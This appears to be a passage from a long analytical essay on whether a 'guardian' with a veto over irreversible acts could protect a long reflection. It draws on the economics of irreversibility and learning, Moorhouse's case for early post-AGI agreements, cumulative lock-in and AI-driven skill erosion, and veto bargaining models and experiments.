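For choices of degree, Epstein's condition depends on a function J(x₁, ξ), the best result the person can expect after choosing x₁ if the signal leads to beliefs ξ about Z. The slope of J with respect to x₁ measures how much a little more x₁ would be worth later. Better information raises the best x₁ if this slope is a convex function of the beliefs, meaning that it curves upwards, and lowers it if the slope is concave. If the slope is neither, the effect can go either way.

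In one of his examples, a planner can pave farmland to build highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. With x₁ as the farmland left intact, the slope is convex, so a planner who expects to learn more paves less today. Information has this effect only if some possible findings would lead to more paving and others would not. If every possible finding would lead the planner to keep all the remaining farms, the precision of the findings would not affect today's choice. Likewise, a century of research during a reflection period would not justify a veto if it could only make people surer of what they already intended to do.

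Savings are an exception. Epstein describes someone who divides their wealth between three periods and learns something about the return on later savings before deciding how much to save later. Although spending is irreversible, the prospect of learning does not always make this person save more at first. The effect depends on their relative risk aversion, α, which also measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. They save more if α is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it equals 1. Learning can reduce saving because someone who can plan better later needs a smaller reserve now.

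Suppose a person has 100 units of wealth and an α of 2. First-period savings keep their value, while each unit of second-period savings becomes either 0.1 or 2 with equal probability. The best amount to save in the first period is 76.7 if the person learns nothing in advance, and 76.1 if they will know the return before making their second-period choice. The prospect of learning therefore makes them only slightly less cautious.

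Economists disagree about how much such exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that other researchers mistook sufficient conditions for the effect for necessary ones. In Epstein's example, a firm orders machines first and hires workers later, and better information can raise or lower the order for machines. Epstein counted this against the general rule. Narain and colleagues reply that flexibility should mean the range of output the firm can still produce. A small order leaves a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and a large order does if they can't. On that measure, better information moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases.

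They accept that the savings case is a real exception. Their later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), traces such failures to an unwillingness to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Salanié and Treich's *Option Value and Flexibility* gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and finds that the effect of future information is clear in all the classical models but ambiguous in general.

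A civilisation that expects to use its resources much better in a few centuries may reasonably use somewhat more of them now. These models therefore weaken any general rule that a wiser future requires thrift today, and they don't support a veto over ordinary consumption. They don't weaken the case for delaying a single yes-or-no act that people expect to learn more about.

### When waiting is irreversible too

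In the simple example, waiting costs 10 and leaves every other option open, but real delays often close some. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". Some people wanted more climate research before governments spent heavily on cutting emissions, but some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so waiting may be the irreversible choice. The money spent on cuts cannot be recovered either, so a rule against irreversible steps does not determine which course to take. Judges face a similar problem when they decide whether to freeze a dispute until trial.

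Suppose the opportunity in the example disappears during the wait with probability d. Waiting is then worth (1 − d)(10 + 40q), so the chance of learning must be higher to justify waiting.

| Chance of losing the opportunity, d | Chance of learning needed to break even, q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.375 |
| 40% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 1 |

Once the chance of losing the opportunity passes 60 per cent, acting now is better even if reflection is certain to find the answer. Harm done during the delay can also cancel the benefit of waiting. If people die because a treatment is blocked, and their deaths count as a loss of 30 on the same scale, then waiting for a certain answer is no better than acting now.

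*Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) shows that irreversibility is usually a reason to start smaller than a planner who ignored the future would. But if adding to a project later carries a fixed cost, it may be better to start larger. For example, a town that expects to need a high sea wall may do better to build it high at once than to pay for the foundations twice.

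In Epstein's model, information arrives automatically as time passes. Some questions about the future may be answered that way, but others may have no answer until somebody tries something. If people can only find out whether a new kind of society works by founding one, a guardian that forbids every attempt keeps q close to zero. It would do better to allow small trials that people can undo.

### Agreements that have to come early

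All these models have a single decision-maker, who can never be worse off for knowing more. When several parties want to make a deal, however, knowing more can leave them worse off. Homeowners can all gain by insuring one another while nobody knows whose house will burn down, but once everyone knows, the owners of the safe houses have no reason to join.

Fin Moorhouse applies this to the long-term future in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). He discusses the run-up to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would greatly accelerate technological progress. He argues that some lasting commitments benefit everyone involved only if they commit while the outcome is still unknown, contrary to the usual advice to wait.

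His main example has two great powers, the United States and China, which each control 10 units of resources. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take almost everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both powers care about orders of magnitude, so the utility of r units is log₁₀(r). At even odds, the expected utility of the race is

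½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2

A guaranteed 100 units would give the same utility, since log₁₀(100) = 2. A binding agreement to share equally would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

If p is the probability that the United States would win, the resources left over after giving each side just enough to make it accept a deal are

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

This surplus is 9,800 at even odds, about 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 879 at 99 per cent. Suppose the odds are even today, and new intelligence will show tomorrow that one side has a 90 per cent chance. The surplus will then fall by more than a third, whichever side is favoured. Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus never grows with waiting, as long as both sides share the same estimates and revise them rationally. The stronger side will no longer accept an equal split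 once its chance of winning exceeds about 92 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the governments' attitude to risk. A government that cared only about its average holdings would value the race at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its share of an equal split, so it would refuse the deal. The case for an early deal therefore assumes that both governments fear losing everything much more than they want to win everything.

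Moorhouse also describes bets on the outcome of reflection. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Without a bet, each will have 50 units whatever the outcome. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if the theory is correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. They can't make this bet once reflection has reached its conclusion, so a guardian that postponed all lasting agreements until then would rule it out permanently.

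#### Objections and safeguards

Enforcement is the hardest practical problem. A power that becomes confident of winning has reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can stop it. Moorhouse considers letting both sides grow in step so that neither gets far ahead, having AI systems punish violations, and creating a joint force to police the terms. He concedes that one side might develop the decisive technology in secret. A shorter agreement would be less risky to sign, but both sides might race to be in the stronger position when it expired. He is "fairly unsure" that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not. A reader commenting on the short version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objects that stronger parties have often broken earlier promises.

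The other main worry is that people will commit before they are wise enough. Moorhouse distinguishes the regret of losing a fair bet from the regret of later realizing that your reasoning was poor from the start. His example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

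He suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test showing that they understand what they are signing. An impartial body could void agreements that were clearly misjudged given what people knew at the time. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may stake, perhaps at 10 per cent. Agreements could also settle who owns resources but not how the owners use them. He admits that none of these would perfectly separate good deals from bad ones.

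The cap reduces the benefit less than one might expect. Suppose the two powers agree only that the winner will hand over 10 per cent. The winner then keeps 9,000 units and the loser has 1,001. At even odds, each side values this arrangement at about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for the race alone. Under log utility, most of the benefit comes from avoiding being left with almost nothing, so a modest transfer secures more than half of what an equal split would.

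### Should a guardian block such a deal?

A binding agreement between the powers would almost certainly count as an irreversible action, because it works only if it is hard to undo. A guardian that read its mandate literally would veto it. But the veto would also be irreversible, because the chance to agree disappears once both sides know who will win.

Whether the guardian should block the treaty depends on what else it can stop. If it can prevent either power from seizing everything, the powers have less need of the treaty and can wait. But if it cannot stop the race between them, blocking the treaty leaves them to gamble on a race that gives the winner nearly all the resources. That outcome would rule out far more possible futures than the treaty would. A guardian that can veto signatures but cannot halt secret weapons programmes could easily be in this position.

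Moorhouse's claim that such deals hurt nobody is weakest for the agreement between the two powers. The 10,000 units represent the resources of the future, and two governments would be dividing them without giving the rest of humanity a say. He argues that two centres of power would at least preserve more moral diversity than one. That is a good reason to prefer the deal to the race, but not to a wider settlement.

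A sensible mandate would allow agreements that commit a limited share of resources, include a way to void them, and leave open how the resources are used. It should be stricter about a jointly built enforcement force that nobody could later switch off, since that could outlast any reason for the deal. This exemption would need precise wording, because a general licence to approve whatever keeps more futures open would have the guardian judging world politics.

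### Whose payoffs?

The models can show when to wait, given a set of payoffs and a chance of learning, but they don't supply either. Someone who thinks a badly planned settlement of the galaxy would be a catastrophe may value that outcome at −80, while someone who thinks it would merely be disappointing may value it at +20. Even if they agree on every fact and probability, the first will want a veto at any q above 0.25 and the second will never want one. Arrow and Fisher's and Epstein's work doesn't show how to combine their answers, because each model has only one set of preferences.

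Moral reflection also fits these models awkwardly because it may change people's preferences. In Epstein's model, people learn about the world while their preferences stay the same. If there are moral facts to discover, reflection can count as learning about them. But if a thousand years of debate only changes what people want, it is unclear whether anyone has learned anything, or why people today should make sacrifices for that change.

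Somebody also has to estimate q. The guardian is badly placed to do it, because its authority lasts only as long as people expect reflection to make progress. An official who reported that the debate had stalled would be giving a reason to abolish their own job.

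## Lock-in that builds up from reversible steps

A guardian that rules on one proposal at a time can approve every step towards an outcome it would have blocked as a whole. The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was the only dependable way in and out of town in bad weather, but in good weather many travellers flew or took the bus. Each of them could still take the train next time. But together they left the railway with too little revenue to cover the cost of passenger service, so it ended the service.

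Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints a passage in which Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose option x, which leads the market to produce a large outcome X. Kahn writes that the same people would not necessarily have voted for X if asked directly.

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Landowners had converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and nobody had planned the overall loss.

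The four-part test of irreversibility would miss such cases because it applies the cost limit to each act separately. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent of the world's output and undoing one step costs 0.01 per cent. The guardian would allow that step and each similar one after it, but undoing a thousand of them would cost 10 per cent, ten times the limit.

### How chance settles an outcome

Steps can also influence one another, so that early ones make later ones of the same kind more likely. The mathematician George Pólya's urn is the simplest model of this. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If there are R red balls after n draws, drawing another red one raises the red share by

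(R + 1)/(n + 3) − R/(n + 2) = (1 − red share)/(n + 3)

The first draw moves the red share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33. As the urn fills, each draw matters less, and the share settles at a final value. Before the first draw, every final value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The last column below shows how much uncertainty about the final share remains on average, measured by its variance.

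| Draws so far | Largest change the next draw could make | Uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 percentage points | 100% |
| 2 | 15 points | 50% |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 17% |
| 100 | 0.96 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.2% |

If the urn holds 68 red balls and 34 blue ones after 100 draws, blue has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending up with the majority. If lock-in means a large fall in uncertainty, the red majority is locked in, even though anyone could undo any single draw by taking out a ball. A guardian that wanted to keep the outcome open would have to step in during the first few draws, when the urn is nearly empty and little seems to be at stake. Once the urn holds many balls, each draw changes the proportions too little to justify a veto.

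MacAskill applies a similar measure to the real world in his Forethought essay on path dependence. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

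In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies, all buyers eventually choose the same technology, whereas in Pólya's urn both colours usually survive. Buyers arrive in random order, and half prefer technology A while half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 more to them than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Buyers follow their own preferences until one technology is more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses the leader, including those who would have preferred the other. It takes about 120 buyers on average to reach that point, and which technology wins depends on the random order in which they arrive.

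The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every buyer chooses A. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 if people had adopted it instead.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that there are few proven cases of harmful lock-in. An early choice may last without doing any harm, or it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They count it as a correctable failure only if people stick with it when a better alternative is known and worth the cost of switching. They argue that this is rare because the owner of a clearly better product can profit by helping customers switch. The usual example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived a superior layout designed by August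 Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime US Navy study in which they suspected he was involved. A 1956 government study found that retraining typists was not worthwhile.

This argument gives a guardian good reason not to treat every lasting habit as a harmful lock-in. It is less reassuring about marshes or political institutions, because nobody owns the alternative and can profit from persuading people to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis were asking whether markets choose inefficient products, but a society could lose its ability to change course even if every product on sale were efficient.

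### Handing work over to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power. These systems serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Governments, for example, need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, the government has a little less reason to respond to its citizens, even if they keep the vote. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence politics.

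The argument assumes that AI will become good enough to replace people in most of these roles, that competition will push institutions to use it, and that people won't organise effectively against the change. It rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and its conference version, *Position* (2025), appeared as a position paper.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption about resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. In his view, people who expect to lose their influence will interpret what is happening and mobilise, and major social conflict may follow. His historical comparisons make resistance plausible, but they don't show how strong it would be or whether it would come early enough.

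*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct study of AI use, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for any of these appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so people may not object to a small loss of independence when it happens. The study covered individuals and did not measure whether institutions were becoming less responsive to them.

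#### Skills that may not come back

Several models from 2026 examine whether people could return to working without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population with skill H, from 0 to 1, that delegates a share D of its work to AI:

rate of change of H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In the simulations, skill stays above 0.8 while the AI's ability is below 0.8 on the same scale. Skill drops to about 0.59 when the AI's ability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.9.

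Park and colleagues conclude that lost skill would barely return even if the AI disappeared, and that a society that delegated its work for a decade might need centuries to recover. Their equation doesn't support such a sharp distinction between partial and total loss. With D at zero, going from no skill to 0.9 takes only about three times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.9. Most of the lock-in in their model comes from people continuing to delegate because the AI is still available and better than they are. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model with stronger lock-in, in which human capacity that has fallen below a threshold keeps declining to zero even after AI use returns to its original level. That result depends on assuming that the threshold exists.

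Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, shows how lock-in can happen while everyone remains free to switch back. In the model, workers tend to copy peers who are doing better. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b, a population of experts adopts AI only if b rises above 1. But once everybody relies on AI and has lost their skill, the first people to give it up do poor work, so few others copy them. With the model's standard settings, the population returns to unaided work only if b falls below 0.32.

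Suppose b is normally 0.6, and a period of low prices raises it to 1.1 for long enough that everyone adopts AI and loses their skill. When prices go back up, b returns to 0.6, but everyone keeps using AI even though experts working alone would do better. Lambiotte assumes that workers compare results without anticipating how badly they will do after switching, and that AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's skill. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), AI-assisted work also becomes less distinctive as more people produce it, so lock-in occurs only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect.

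There is much better evidence for these models' claim that skills decline than for their claim that skills fail to return. Park and colleagues fitted their forgetting rate to one observed decline in each of four fields, so they could not test the shape of the curve. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools too. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decline but not their threshold.

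Two studies of colonoscopy come closer to a direct test, but their results conflict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors in clinics that introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

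Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either. The trial was small, and some doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, so it can't rule out a modest decline. But it is the more relevant of the two to a guardian, because it tested what happens after people give up the AI.

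### Rules that add the steps together

Environmental law has dealt with cumulative effects for decades. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that told agencies to consider effects that were "individually minor but collectively significant" and barred them from making a project look harmless by breaking it into small parts. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for reviewing one upgrade to a gas pipeline separately from three connected upgrades.

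Both rules have since lost much of their force. The Council removed its regulations in an interim rule that took effect in April 2025, and made the removal final in January 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the separate drilling and refining that the line might encourage. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broad such studies should be.

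Both duties survive in part. The Act still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed action, and in 2025 the Council advised them that this applies whether or not those effects are called cumulative. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (Supreme Court, 1976) still supports studying related proposals together when they are pending before the same agency at the same time. Courts can still object to an artificially divided project, but they no longer have a government-wide regulation to rely on, and they must defer more to the agency on where one project ends and the next begins. Some other statutes contain their own tests. Under the Clean Water Act, for instance, the Army Corps of Engineers may issue a general permit for a class of small projects only if their effects are minimal both separately and cumulatively.

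European law is stricter about small projects with no common owner. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting projects below certain sizes from environmental assessment without considering their combined effect. Peat extraction had destroyed large areas of bog without assessment, because each site was below the threshold.

A rule against splitting a proposal into smaller ones would be easy to add to a guardian's mandate. If a company divided a billion digital minds among a thousand subsidiaries, the guardian could treat the subsidiaries' projects as one proposal. This works because there is a plan for the guardian to reassemble. The travellers to Ithaca had no shared plan, so only a duty to consider cumulative effects would cover them. The US version of that duty requires an agency to study the cumulative effects, but doesn't require it to refuse a project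 because of them.

The carbon budget goes further and limits the total. Global warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes in the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A single tonne therefore adds less than a trillionth of a degree, and a test of individual acts would never block it. The same relationship lets scientists calculate how much more people can emit before warming reaches a given level. In late 2025 the Global Carbon Project, a research network, estimated that 170 billion tonnes remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or about four years of emissions at the current rate. No world body has the power to stop emissions when the budget runs out.

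### Acts or totals

A guardian that judges only single acts will miss outcomes like the loss of the Ithaca trains. But if it judges running totals, almost anything can fall within its authority, because even a bus ticket or a request to a chatbot adds to some total. Hanson's warning that protecting the reflection would require something like a world government is most convincing here, because a guardian that could block every contribution to every worrying trend would have a veto over ordinary life. Three compromises might reduce the problem.

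#### Caps on a few totals

The mandate could set limits on a few quantities, such as the share of reachable star systems that anyone has claimed and the number of digital minds in existence, and let the guardian veto further additions once a limit is reached. People could do as they liked below the limit without the guardian examining each act. Carbon suits this method because every tonne does the same damage and scientists can estimate the total.

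Most kinds of lock-in have no such convenient unit. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how the skill is divided between users and non-users. A cap on AI use could therefore be needlessly strict in one country and take effect too late in another. Caps also encourage people to hurry, because a guardian that can only veto can't divide an allowance among them the way a government can divide a carbon budget among industries. Whoever acts first uses up the allowance, so a cap on claims to star systems could set off the rush to settle space that the guardian was meant to prevent.

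#### Scheduled reviews

Reviewers could assess every ten years, say, whether humanity could still undo the combined effect of everything the guardian had allowed. This would require much less day-to-day supervision, and the reviewers could consider trends that the mandate's drafters had not foreseen.

This kind of lock-in is hard to detect in time. In Pólya's urn, five-sixths of the uncertainty has gone after ten draws, when a reviewer would see only a dozen balls. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described the same problem with new technologies, which are easiest to change before anyone knows what their effects will be. A guardian that finds an accumulation too late can block further steps but cannot order people to reverse it. In Lambiotte's model, a ban on new AI users would have no effect if everyone was already a user.

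Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, claims that procedures for challenging AI decisions would delay an irreversible loss of human control but not prevent it. The loss would come after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. These figures come from a simulation, so they are very weak evidence. His worry that reviewers may lose the expertise they need is more useful, and it would apply to a review of AI that relied on the same AI for its analysis. He proposes protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems.

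#### Keeping exits usable

The last compromise lets the trend continue but protects the means of reversing it. A hospital could use AI for every scan as long as enough of its doctors could still read scans without it. Keeping the old equipment would not be enough. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations that remove an AI system often expect human ability to return by itself, then find they lack skilled staff and confidence in their own judgement.

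Practice is the obvious way to preserve skills, and the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots do more manual flying, but a lot of practice may be needed. In Park and colleagues' simulations with a very capable AI, doing a fifth of all tasks without it raises skill by 92 per cent, from 0.16 to only 0.31. Skill passes the halfway mark only when people do two-fifths of their tasks unaided. Faster retraining might help more. When Lambiotte doubles the speed of relearning, the value of AI below which the population returns to unaided work rises from 0.32 to 0.49, but the speed of forgetting has no effect on that threshold.

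Somebody has to pay to keep these exits available. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how much firms spend on maintaining their workers' skills, and finds that this depends partly on how easily workers can change employers. The railway to Ithaca had a similar problem, because people who flew in good weather benefited from having the train in reserve but paid nothing for it.

A guardian that can only block actions cannot order training or subsidise a railway, so a legislature would have to do that. The guardian could still veto a single visible act that closes the last exit, such as cancelling the last train or dismissing the last controllers who can run a power grid by hand. To stop people from weakening an exit gradually, the mandate would need to set a minimum level of service, such as a number of controllers who have run the grid without AI in the past year. The guardian could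 then block any cut below that minimum without supervising everyone who used the AI.

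## How much power a veto gives: bargaining models and experiments

A company that expects a guardian to refuse its plan has a reason to change the plan before submitting it. The guardian can then influence what the company builds without proposing anything or using its veto. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures, and their work gives reason to doubt that a body that can only block is weak.

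### A veto on a single scale

The standard model goes back to Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) explains it using the US Congress and the president. A proposer offers a point on a scale, and the other side either accepts it or vetoes it, which leaves the default in force. Each side wants the result to be as close as possible to its own ideal.

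Suppose the scale measures how much of nearby space a company settles. The default is 0, the company's ideal is 10 and the guardian's is 3. A veto would leave the guardian with 0, which is three points from its ideal, so it accepts anything up to three points away on the other side, which is 6. In general, a guardian whose ideal p is above the default q accepts anything between

q and 2p − q

The company knows this, proposes 6, and the guardian accepts. Without the veto the company would have chosen 10, so the veto has moved the result by four points. But the guardian likes 6 no better than the default of 0, so the company gets the whole gain from the agreement.

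The guardian's power depends on how it views the default, which is doing nothing. If that led to 2 instead of 0, the guardian could refuse anything above 4. But if doing nothing were bad enough to count as −4, it would accept 10, and its veto would change nothing. A guardian therefore has the least leverage in an emergency, when it most wants somebody to act.

The guardian never uses its veto in this model, because the company never submits a plan it knows will fail. Cameron and McCarty conclude that an observer cannot infer how powerful the veto is from the number of vetoes. A guardian that had blocked nothing in 50 years might have reshaped every large project in that time. The political scientist David Primo showed in 2002 that letting the company try again after a veto makes no difference, as long as each side knows what the other wants.

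### A veto over irreversible acts only

The minimal guardian has a narrower veto. Suppose that larger settlements are harder to undo, and that the mandate counts them as "irreversible" only above a certain size. The company can then choose any settlement up to that size without approval. After a veto, it can still choose the largest settlement that needs no approval, so that threshold replaces 0 as the default.

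| Where the line is | What the company does after a veto | Most the guardian will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything needs approval) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | Nothing above the line | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | Nothing above the line | 8 |
| 10 (nothing needs approval) | 10 | Not applicable | 10 |

Narrowing the mandate makes the guardian stronger at first. With the line at 3, it gets exactly what it wants, because it can refuse every larger plan knowing that the company will settle for 3. The guardian's position weakens only once the line moves past 3.

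The guardian's leverage therefore depends on who decides which acts count as irreversible. A guardian that drew the line itself would put it at 3, and a company would put it at 10. Drawing the line can bring the guardian more than a veto over everything, which brings it only 6. Some scholars believe that custom once allowed US presidents to veto bills only to protect the Constitution, and Cameron and McCarty mention that this custom later broke down.

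The example assumes that larger settlements are harder to reverse. If the company could make a large settlement easy to withdraw, it could escape the veto, and the mandate is meant to encourage that kind of change.

### Doubt, threats and reputation

Proposers rarely know exactly what a guardian will accept. Suppose the company thinks the guardian's ideal might be 1 instead of 3. A guardian that strict would refuse anything above 2. The company can safely offer 2, or offer 6 and risk a veto. By Cameron and McCarty's formula, it should take the risk if the chance of facing the strict guardian is less than two-thirds. In this version of the model, vetoes happen when the company takes the risk and the guardian turns out to be strict.

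A guardian whose ideal is 3 would like the company to believe that its ideal is 1, because an offer of 2 is much closer to 3 than an offer of 6 is. It may veto an offer of 5, which it prefers to the default, to look strict and get a better offer next time. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) analyses such strategic vetoes by presidents. He expects fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session, when a president has no later offer to influence. By the same logic, a guardian close to its expiry date would have less reason to bluff.

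Threats can work in a similar way. In a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, Congress concedes more after a president threatens a veto, although some presidents who make the threat would have signed the original bill. Cameron and McCarty say that many predictions of such models have found systematic support in a variety of institutions. They mostly discuss legislatures and executives, whose members openly pursue their own policies.

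Proposers can also manipulate what the guardian believes. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses what evidence to produce before the vote. If the veto holder's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the proposer does best either by revealing nothing or by running a simple test with two possible results. It gains from the test when it expects enough disagreement with the veto holder. A guardian that relied on a company's own safety tests would be open to this manipulation, so its detecting body needs investigators who can run other tests.

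In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), the proposer's uncertainty helps the veto holder. An uncertain proposer sometimes does best by offering a whole menu, and the veto holder then often gets its first choice. In the example, a company that submitted every version from 0 to 10 and asked the guardian to pick one would end up with 3. The mandate could prevent this by making the guardian rule on each version separately and letting the company choose among those the guardian clears.

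### Committees with one veto player

In laboratory experiments, economists have mostly studied vetoes by having small groups divide money. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Voting And Vetoing*, Winter (1994) found that when some committee members can block any decision, the members without a veto earn nothing. He also examined deadlines and extra non-veto members as ways to reduce the veto holders' power.

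Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared three-member committees that had one veto player with committees that had none. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*, the money to be divided shrank by 50 per cent after each failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5 per cent in the others. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes the results. Veto players who made a proposal got significantly more than other proposers, though less than the theory implies. Committees with a veto player also took longer to agree, especially when the money shrank slowly, mainly because the other members could not get their proposals passed immediately. When the money shrank quickly, members without a veto accepted less.

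Those results combine the effects of two powers, since the veto players could also propose. Kagel and colleagues ran an additional treatment to separate them and found that the power to veto mattered more than the power to propose. This is the most direct experimental evidence against the idea that blocking is a weak power.

A guardian of a long reflection might have an even stronger position than these veto players. In the experiment, delay shrank the money for everybody, but the guardian would lose little by waiting, while the company's investors would lose a great deal.

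Limiting a veto should still reduce what proposers concede. In *Why do People Veto?* (2000), an experiment with three degrees of veto power, proposers feared a stronger veto more. Veto holders cared about having a veto but not about its strength.

### When each agreement becomes the next default

A guardian would rule on many cases over many years, and each outcome could become the starting point for the next. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) studied this situation in theory and in the laboratory. In every round, three players, one of whom always has a veto, divide a fixed sum. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player support it. If it fails, the previous round's division applies again.

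Suppose there are 60 units, of which the veto player has 30, player A has 30 and player B has none. When the veto player gets to propose, it can take everything from A and buy B's vote with a small part of it. B asks for more than a token amount, because a richer veto player will be harder to bargain with later. If δ measures how much players care about the next round compared with this one, B's price is

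δ / (3 − 2δ) × A's share

With δ at one half, the veto player can get the vote it needs by offering a quarter of A's share, or 7.5 units, and its own share rises to 52.5. The next time it proposes, it can get A's vote for about 1.9 units and keep 58.1. With δ at three-quarters, it must offer half, so its share rises more slowly, first to 45 and then to 52.5. It refuses any cut in the meantime, so its share never falls. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect.

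He proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player ends up with almost everything, whatever the initial division. But when players are patient enough, there are also equilibria in which all three keep a share. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* presents a model in which patient players who start with large shares protect each other from the veto player.

Nunnari's most useful result for a guardian is that, in the class of equilibria he considers most reasonable, a veto player who can never propose keeps its original share forever but gains nothing more. If it has even a small chance to propose, it eventually takes everything, though a smaller chance makes this take longer.

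Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students at the University of California San Diego in eight sessions. In each round, players divided 60 units, worth $2. A die roll then determined whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was one half in some sessions and three-quarters in the others, and the higher probability gave players more reason to think ahead.

| | Continued with probability ½ | Continued with probability ¾ |
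|---|---|---|
| Committees | 320 | 160 |
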